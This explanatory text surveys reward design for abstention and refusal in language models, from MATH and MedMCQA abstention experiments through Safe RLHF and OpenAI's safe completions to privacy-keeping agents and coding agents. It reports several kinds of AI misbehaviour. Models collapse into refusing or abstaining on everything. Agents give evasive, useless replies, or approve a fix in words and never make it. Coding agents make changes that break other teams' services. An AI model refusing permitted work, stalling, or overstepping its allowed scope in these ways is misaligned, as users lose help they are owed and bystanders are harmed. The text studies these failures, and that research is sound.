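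They also passed questions down a chain of models, from the one trained at λ = 10 to the one trained at λ = 0, and stopped at the first answer. On MATH, this chain got 90.0 per cent of questions right with an average of 1.58 queries per question. Sampling the λ = 0 model sixteen times and taking the most common answer got 91.1 per cent right, but used about ten times as many queries. An abstention does less damage in such a chain because the question goes to the next model.

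### Two models on the same medical questions

The same reward can have different effects on models of different ability. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance-exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned −1. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered.

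| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With a threshold of 25 per cent, neither model ever abstained, which makes sense because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.25 to 0.3. Before training it answered about 47 per cent of the questions correctly, so a threshold of 50 per cent or more was above its average accuracy. Qwen started at about 67 per cent and abstained much less.

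Despite the trend, Qwen clearly improved on its starting point only when abstention was set at 0.3. Before any training, and with "I don't know" available, it got 65.4 per cent of questions right and 27.3 per cent wrong. Training with abstention at 0 left the errors unchanged and lowered the correct answers to 55.7 per cent, so the model scored lower even on the reward it was trained with. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

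### When every sampled answer abstains

Granite's complete abstention is an extreme form of avoidance, and group-based training can make it hard to reverse. If all eight sampled responses to a question are "I don't know", they all earn the same reward. Each reward then equals the group's mean, so the group gives the model no signal to start answering. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note this problem in *CalibraRL* for their own method, which also compares rewards within a group. Changing the reward for abstaining doesn't help, because the group's mean changes by the same amount.

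Such groups quickly become common. If a model abstains with probability 0.97 on each sample, 78 per cent of its groups of eight contain only abstentions, and at 0.999 the figure is 99 per cent. An occasional answer helps only if it is correct, since a wrong one makes answering less likely. The model can still recover through training on other questions, because the same network handles all of them. Some versions of GRPO also penalise drift from the starting model, which pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour even when the rewards are all equal.

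Mohamadi and colleagues observed both recovery and permanent collapse. At λ = 10, the logic-puzzle model abstained on 97 per cent of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on 10 per cent by step 300. At λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. The threshold at λ = 20 is 95 per cent, and a model still learning to solve the puzzles is rarely that reliable, so abstaining may have been its best policy at first. If it then stopped answering, it could no longer learn that it had become reliable enough to answer.

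That collapse was a failure of training, because always abstaining was not the best policy under the penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with the λ = 20 penalty, it earned 0.559 per puzzle, compared with 0 for a model that always abstains. The same small network could therefore have done much better. Loss of signal is a plausible cause, but the formatting rule may have contributed. A response that broke the required format or ran past 4,096 tokens (word fragments) lost λ/2, or 10 points at λ = 20, and a short "I don't know" avoids that risk.

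Granite's collapse on the medical questions is different, because always abstaining was close to the best it could do. That strategy earns 0.30 per question when the reward for abstaining is 0.3. The version trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining still answered about a fifth of the questions, and would have earned about 0.32 under the 0.3 reward. With so few test questions, this difference could easily be chance. The remedy in that case is to lower the reward for abstaining, and at −0.25 Granite abstained on only 7 per cent of questions.

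Wei and colleagues found a third way to cause a collapse, which was to replace the judge. With a simple rule-based checker instead of a language model, their model abstained on about 96 per cent of questions and got essentially none right. They attribute this to the cruder signal. Suppose a checker rejects a fraction r of correct answers because of their wording. The model then seems to be right with probability q(1 − r), and answering pays only when

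$$q > \frac{t}{1-r}.$$

At a threshold of t = 0.5, if a checker rejects half of correct answers, abstaining is the best policy even for a model that is always right. The language-model judge prevented the collapse without any change to the rewards.

The opposite failure occurs when a model never abstains in training. It can't learn that abstaining is worthwhile, because no group contains an abstention to compare with the answers. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03 per cent of MATH problems, so about one in 400 groups of eight would contain an abstention. After training with the reward at −0.25, it solved 66 per cent, got 34 per cent wrong and never abstained.

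Jha and colleagues tried to teach the model to abstain with supervised examples before the reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30 per cent of the correct answers in the examples with "I don't know". In another, they replaced the answers to questions that the original model had got wrong. Both versions produced abstentions on MATH, but with far fewer correct answers. After the second version, training with the same reward of −0.25 led to 81 per cent abstentions and only 8.6 per cent correct answers. The run that solved 66 per cent used the same reward and network, so the difference came from the supervised examples.

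Another flaw of the random labels is that Granite learned to abstain without learning when to. After the random warm-up and training at −0.25, it abstained on 21 per cent of the medical questions, but it was right on only 49 per cent of those it answered, almost the same as before training. Jha and colleagues suggest including fewer "I don't know" examples, which seems sensible, but they had not yet tested it.

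Zhang and colleagues set the reward for abstaining separately for each question, using the other responses in the group to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50 per cent. If a group contains three correct answers and one wrong one, the estimate is 0.19 and each abstention earns −0.31. With one correct and three wrong, the estimate is 0.81 and each abstention earns +0.31. The penalty for a wrong answer is also larger when the model assigned that answer a high probability. Zhang and colleagues report more reliable answers on three sets of questions. Their method should discourage needless abstention while some responses in a group still give answers, but it can't bring answers back once every response abstains.

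### One model for many thresholds

Training a new model for every penalty takes a lot of compute, and Kalai and colleagues assume in their proposal that a single model can follow whatever threshold the question states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH by varying λ during training and writing its value in the prompt. The model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the smallest and largest λ, compared with 34 points for separately trained models.

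He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace a similar failure in an earlier method to a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's mean, standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong. The mean is −λ/4 and the standard deviation is about 0.433λ, so each wrong answer's adjusted score is

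$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/4}{0.433\,\lambda} \approx -1.73.$$

In any group with only two different rewards, the penalty cancels, so a wrong answer counts the same at λ = 1 as at λ = 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

They therefore left out the division, but without it a wrong answer loses 9 points at a target of 90 per cent, and penalties this large can dominate training and make it unstable. Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − t solves this by changing them to 0.1, 0 and −0.9, while the threshold stays at 90 per cent. But rewards this small gave the model too weak a signal to learn to abstain, so He and colleagues started with the full rewards and gradually introduced the multiplication during training.

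They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, stating targets between 0 and 90 per cent in the prompts, and tested it on eight sets of questions. As the stated target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, abstentions rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68 to 81 per cent. Results for the earlier method and for a model trained with a fixed penalty hardly changed.

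A single model can therefore learn to respond to a stated accuracy target, but it doesn't yet meet the target. He and colleagues wanted accuracy on answered questions to be at least as high as the target, but when the target was 90 per cent, accuracy averaged 81 per cent. The threshold formula guarantees the target accuracy only if the model acts on the true probability that each answer is correct. If the model overestimates that probability, it answers too often, whatever the penalty.

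### Training the model or checking its answers

A designer can also leave the model unchanged and decide afterwards which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. Their rewards were 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at t.

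In the simplest check, the program prompts the original model to say whether its answer is true. The program converts the response into a probability, corrects that probability using 500 questions with known answers, and shows the answer only if the result exceeds t. Terven and colleagues also trained a separate selector to judge answers, using 8,000 correct and incorrect examples. They tested both methods on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, at thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent.

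| Method | Answered | Wrong among answered | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's corrected confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26.4 | 4.5 |

The selector gave about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions without adding errors. Reinforcement learning on the answering model produced no consistent gains. This comparison doesn't show that selectors are better in general, because each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions, while the selector trained on 2,000, and the runs began without supervised warm-up.

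The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a second set of general-knowledge questions. It did better than the simple check but still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have earned more. Terven and colleagues fitted its probabilities on TriviaQA and did not adjust them for the new questions. They also marked answers by exact matching, which can reject a correct answer in unfamiliar wording. A selector that overestimates its accuracy on new material shows too many wrong answers, and changing the rewards can't correct that unless someone measures its accuracy on that material.

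## Refusal and withdrawal in language models trained to avoid harm

A language model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing to answer, much as the vase robot can avoid breaking anything by standing still. If refusing is not penalized and counts as harmless, a model trained only to avoid harm can get the best possible score by refusing every request. Such a model would be useless, even though it would pass any test that only counts harmful answers.

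Suppose a model earns 1 point for helpfulness whenever it answers a request, loses λ points if the answer is harmful, and earns 0 for refusing. As with abstention on factual questions, the model should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds a threshold, here 1/λ. The threshold is 10% at λ = 10 and 1% at λ = 100. A large λ therefore leads to over-refusal, in which the model also refuses many harmless requests that look slightly suspicious, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Scoring is harder than for factual questions because no answer key shows how harmful an answer is or how much help a refusal withholds.

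### Zero cost on the border between safe and unsafe

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people give only one overall preference, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked for two separate rankings instead. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A response that complies in detail ranks higher for helpfulness, and one that refuses and mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators also agreed with each other more often on the separate questions, 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per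 cent on a single overall preference.

The two rankings train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. Rankings alone can't determine where zero lies, which was also true for the programs that learned from comparisons of flight segments. For the cost model, the annotators therefore also labelled each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm.

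Dai and colleagues combined the rankings and the labels by imagining a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and has a cost of 0. A harmful label then means that the response is worse than y₀, and a safe label means that it is better. The training treats the probability of a harmful label as

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(C(y)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C(y)}}.$$

A cost of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, a cost of 2 to about 88 per cent and a cost of −3 to about 5 per cent. These figures are approximate because the cost model also has to fit the rankings.

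The baseline here is a borderline response, which has a cost of zero. A clear refusal should have a cost well below zero, which gives the model credit for being safer than it had to be. The location of zero matters because Dai and colleagues set a limit on cost and adjusted the penalty weight λ to meet it. If λ were fixed, the location of zero would make no difference.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. That is hard to guarantee for everything a model might write, so they limited the average cost instead. The problem became

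$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le b,$$

where x is the prompt, y is the response and b is the limit.

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 6, the average is −3, which meets even the strictest limit that Dai and colleagues used. A model could therefore give one person a harmful answer and still meet the limit by refusing nine others. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method called HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and another, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs as a whole.

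### A penalty weight that follows the average cost

Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ. The language model learns from the combined score

$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{1 + \lambda}.$$

At λ = 1, helpfulness and cost have equal weight. At λ = 4, cost has 80 per cent of the weight. After each step, λ changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\bar C_k - b),$$

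where C̄ is a moving average of recent costs and α is a learning rate. In the second round of training, λ started at 0.5, with α = 0.04 and b = −3. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, and λ rises to 0.52. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to 0.48. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive.

This discourages needless refusal, because once the average cost is below the limit, making responses safer is rewarded less and less and helpfulness counts for more. The rule has the same purpose as adjusting λ after each loss in a robot's operation, but here λ is adjusted during training, and the finished model has no λ.

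Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers wrote prompts to provoke harmful responses from the latest version and added them to the training.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Main change in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Lower cost |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | Fewer harmful responses |
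| 3 | −3 | 1 | More helpful, with most still harmless |

Over the three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. Human judges also compared pairs of responses, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness. A model that had become safe by refusing everything would be very unlikely to win so many comparisons on helpfulness.

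They also trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 judged that they improved the model less than the adjusted λ did. In principle, the best policy under a limit on average cost is also a best policy for some fixed weight. Adjusting λ therefore probably helps by finding a good weight during training, rather than by reaching a balance that no fixed weight could.

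The limit depends on the accuracy of the cost model, which put about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero in the second and third rounds. Scoring a harmless answer as harmful pushes λ up and steers the language model away from that kind of answer. The evaluation also concentrated on dangerous subjects, using prompts from the 14 harm categories and from the attempts to provoke harmful responses, along with others from open datasets. Counting refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous would test over-refusal more directly. The experiment is three years old and used a single small model that was initially weak in both helpfulness and safety.

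### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Safe RLHF judges helpfulness by how well a response does what the user asked, so a refusal ranks low on helpfulness however good its reasons are. By contrast, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward OpenAI used for GPT-5 that can give a refusal a high score if it offers the user something useful.

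Refusal training taught OpenAI's earlier models to judge from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse outright. One test prompt asked in neutral, technical language for the details of a circuit to ignite a small amount of pyrotechnic material, and OpenAI's o3 model answered in full. When a second prompt asked for the same details in more suspicious wording, o3 replied only that it couldn't help. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but refusal training had made the response depend on the user's apparent intent. Intent is hard to judge for dual-use requests, where a legitimate question could also serve a harmful purpose.

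The newer training, called safe completion, scores the response instead of classifying the request. One reward model gives a safety score s between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets something in between. A second reward model gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives. The reward is the product

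$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The following scores are invented to illustrate how this works for a request that the model may answer only in general terms.

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer, borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General guidance within the policy | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
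| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

A bare refusal receives almost no reward, about as little as a severe violation, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The best response here is general guidance. Because s depends on severity, the product gives a mild violation a higher reward than a severe one, whereas a reward that checks only whether the model correctly refused scores all wrong answers the same.

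The product has no λ, but it still trades harm off against helpfulness. A borderline answer scores higher than a safe one whenever its safety score is greater than the safe answer's helpfulness divided by its own. In the table, the detailed answer scores higher than the refusal with alternatives because 0.5 is greater than 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If more useful alternatives raised the refusal's helpfulness to 0.5, the refusal would score higher.

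The reward for a safe response also matters when the model is unsure how the safety model will judge an answer. Suppose a complete answer has h = 1, its safety score is either 1 or 0, and the chance of a 0 is p. If the best safe response earns 0.4, then by the threshold formula for factual questions, the complete answer is the better choice until p exceeds 60 per cent. If the only alternative were a bare refusal worth 0.05, the complete answer would be the better choice until p exceeded 95 per cent. Since no response can score below zero, only the reward for the safe alternative discourages the model from risking a violation. An additive penalty could rule out such risks by giving a severe violation a score far below zero.

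This calculation covers only the reward. Before the reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains the model on example responses that apply the written policy, so that it learns to choose between a complete answer, restricted guidance and a refusal with alternatives. A model that has learned the policy well may rarely be very uncertain whether an answer violates it.

### When OpenAI's rules still require a refusal

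OpenAI had to rewrite part of its policy to make restricted guidance possible. The earlier rules on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse any prompt that asked for advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled such a request. Yuan and colleagues consider this appropriate for the first version of GPT-4 but too blunt for later models. The new rules concern whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. If a user asks for car thieves' most effective methods, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known ones but no working instructions.

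The policy requires the model to politely decline when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if the user asks only for general information that would otherwise be allowed. The reward still discourages the model from refusing every request.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in design, training data and general ability. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

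In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and openly malicious ones. Yuan and colleagues also report that the remaining violations were less severe and that the models were substantially more helpful. The production models showed a similar pattern. One would expect the safety gain on dual-use prompts, since a refusal-trained model fully answers any such prompt it treats as innocent.

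The gain in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The grader rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the averages include only responses that it judged safe. This prevents a dangerous answer from counting as helpful, but it means that the averages for two models may cover different prompts. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives complete but unsafe answers to half of the dual-use prompts and refuses the rest. Its average then includes only the refusals, so it looks less helpful than it was, although it shouldn't have given the excluded answers. The helpfulness score therefore has to be read alongside the safety rate. The comparison is also OpenAI's evaluation of its own method, and a grader that applies the same content policy as the training can't be used to check whether that policy correctly separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

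Researchers have since tried to improve refusals without retraining the model on a new reward. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This may help a user whose request the model rightly refuses. It does less for someone whose harmless request the model wrongly refuses, since they still don't get the answer.

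### Agents that protect private information

An agent acting for someone can withdraw without openly refusing, by replying politely and at length but getting nothing done. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that negotiate or correspond for a user who needs to keep information from the other party. For example, a tenant's agent writes to a leasing office that would benefit from knowing the tenant's maximum rent and signing deadline. The agent should reveal neither and still get the flat.

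During training, another language model plays the other party. It reads the agent's reply without seeing the private facts and lists what it can infer. A judge model then compares this list and the reply with the facts and calculates the leakage L, a number between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to more sensitive facts. Suppose there are three private facts with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the reply fully reveals only the second. The leakage is 2/6, or 0.33. The judge also gives the reply a utility U of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 for how well it served the user. The reward is

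$$R = U - 0.5\,L.$$

If the reply in the example has a utility of 0.67, it earns about 0.50.

An agent can easily avoid leaks by saying nothing of substance, but the utility term makes this a poor choice in most cases. If such a reply has a utility of 0.33, it earns 0.33. A reply that reveals everything earns 0.5 if it is perfectly useful, which is more than withdrawing earns, but only 0.17 if its utility is 0.67, which is less. If λ were 1 instead of 0.5, withdrawing would earn more than even a perfectly useful reply that reveals everything.

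A utility score of 0 is hard to interpret as a baseline because the judge's scale defines it as severe harm or a clear disadvantage to the user. A score of 0.33 means limited benefit with important omissions, and the scale has no separate score for a reply that leaves the user's position unchanged. A useless reply may therefore get 0.33, which makes withdrawal somewhat more attractive than it would be if such a reply got 0.

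Huang and colleagues trained three small open models with this reward and with a second one that taught them to resist manipulation. In all three, leakage fell and utility rose.

| Model | Utility before | Utility after | Leakage before | Leakage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.5% | 59.5% | 57.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 62.8% | 37.0% | 5.6% |
| Marin-8B | 51.5% | 62.5% | 56.6% | 13.0% |

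They also looked for withdrawal directly, counting a reply as evasive if it had no leakage and a utility of at most 0.33. With the main settings, the share of evasive replies rose only from 0.3 to 1.4 per cent during training. The average reply became about a fifth shorter.

Huang and colleagues found a much higher figure in a different check, in which they sorted 100 replies from the trained Marin-8B by hand. In 62 the agent achieved its task without leaking, and in 14 it achieved the task but leaked. Another 19 leaked nothing but had low utility, and the remaining 5 leaked and had low utility. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 1.4 and 19 per cent. The models may differ, or the people sorting the replies may have used a different threshold for low utility. Either way, 1.4 per cent shouldn't be taken as the general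 rate of withdrawal under this reward.

Whether a reply makes progress or stalls is often a matter of judgement. In one exchange about a flat, the leasing office asked when the tenant wanted to sign and whether he was considering other properties. The tenant's agent answered neither question and asked about the address, the size and the application process. Huang and colleagues count this as progress because the tenant needs those facts before he commits. It would be stalling if the other party's question were the natural first step. When four people rated 60 replies for utility, their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.74, which is good agreement but leaves room for dispute over such cases.

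### How withdrawal can raise a score

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on tasks unrelated to private information, to test whether general ability would make it more loyal. Two of the resulting models learned from stories. Their results, and those of an earlier method for training loyal agents, show how a combined score can hide withdrawal.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Utility | Leakage | U − 0.5L |
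|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 57.7% | 0.24 |
| Earlier loyalty method | 38.7% | 29.2% | 0.24 |
| Stories (two models) | 44–46% | 21–22% | 0.33–0.35 |
| U − 0.5L, with the manipulation reward | 59.5% | 19.0% | 0.50 |

The story-trained models scored about 0.1 higher on loyalty, but their share of evasive replies rose from 0.5 to 19.6 per cent, and their median reply shrank from 116 words to 62. Evasive replies protect the user's secrets but do not help the user. When one of these models had to arrange an urgent heart examination for a patient with chest pain, it replied that it was not a medical professional. In a workplace discrimination case with a filing deadline, it said that it wasn't sure what the other party was asking.

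Whether the score improves depends on λ. The story-trained models lose 7 to 8 points of utility and avoid about 36 points of leakage, so they score higher than the original model for any λ above about 0.2. The model trained on the loyalty reward has more utility and less leakage than the story-trained models, so it scores higher than they do at every λ. Reporting utility and leakage separately makes this difference visible. The earlier loyalty method halved leakage but lost so much utility that the combined score stayed the same.

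The effect of the utility term is harder to isolate. The direct test would be to train one model on U − 0.5L and another on leakage alone, with everything else the same. An empty reply would be among the best possible under leakage alone. The story-trained models are only indirect evidence for this, because they differed from the loyalty-trained models in both training data and objective, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that evasive replies can lower leakage, but not how often a model trained on leakage alone would learn to give them.

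With an equal mix of the two training tasks, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.25 to 0.5 cut Qwen3-4B's leakage from 49.8 to 25.8 per cent. The heavier penalty did not make this model withdraw, as its utility rose slightly, from 54.4 to 57.3 per cent. Each setting had only one training run, so the small rise in utility may be due to chance, and two values of λ are too few to show where withdrawal would begin.

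Results from PrincipalBench, an outside set of cases on loyalty to a user, support the same conclusion. On its measure of over-refusal, Qwen3-4B failed in 45 of 108 cases before training and in 12 after. Learning to guard information evidently did not make this model refuse more in general, although 108 cases can't rule out over-refusal in other kinds of work.

### A harm penalty in the instructions

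In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested whether agents respond to a penalty for harm when they learn of the penalty only from their instructions. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna worked on separate programming tasks in the same codebase. One agent needed a change to a file that belonged to the other. Services run by absent teams also depended on that file, and in every task the obvious change would break at least one of those services. A more careful change would have met the first agent's needs without harming anyone.

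Each agent normally earned 10 points for every test that its own work passed. In the penalty condition, both agents also lost 10 points for every failed test of an absent team's service, and they saw a running record of their losses. The owner of the file gained no points for helping in either condition. With the penalty, helping could also lose points, so an agent that cared only about points would have had no reason to help.

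Each condition consisted of 20 sequences of 10 tasks. Without the penalty, the owner helped in 77.5 per cent of tasks, and 43.9 per cent of this help was harmful. With the penalty, the figures were 70.5 and 24.1 per cent. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of tasks.

| Outcome | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 68 | 34 |
| Safe help | 87 | 107 |
| No help | 45 | 59 |

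The penalty halved the number of tasks with harmful help, while safe help and no help both became more common. The overall rate of help fell by 7 percentage points, and so did the success rate of the agents that needed it. The owners did about as well on their own tasks as before. A report needs to include both harm and the overall rate of help to show the lost help and the shift towards safer changes.

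Choudhury and colleagues describe six tasks in which they compared an agent's behaviour with and without the penalty. In four of them, the agent replaced a harmful change with a safe one. In one of these four, a service needed a higher limit on the number of results per page. Without the penalty, the agent raised the limit for every service from 100 to 1,000. With the penalty, it added a separate setting for that service and left the general limit at 100.

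In the other two tasks, the agent stopped helping. One of these changes would have altered the numerical codes that other services relied on, so declining it prevented harm. In the other task, the owner had originally made a safe change that kept one service's logs for longer and left the general rule as it was. With the penalty, the owner approved of the same change in words but never made it, and so avoided giving help that would have harmed nobody. It is less clear whether this was a loss to the designer, because the system's rules didn't authorise the owner to give this help.

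The evidence that agents gave safer help is stronger than the evidence that they withdrew help. If the 200 tasks in each condition were independent, the fall in the harmful share from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but the fall in the rate of help from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent could easily happen by chance. The tasks weren't fully independent, because agents remembered earlier tasks in the same sequence, so the real uncertainty is greater. The six examples show that both responses occur, but Choudhury and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how common each response is.

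The comparison also covers only one model and one size of penalty. The agents received both a penalty and a record of the harm, so the comparison can't separate the effect of losing points from the effect of learning that something had broken. The penalty also didn't change the model itself, whereas a penalty in training would. An agent trained on these points for thousands of tasks might learn that never helping is the safest way to keep them.
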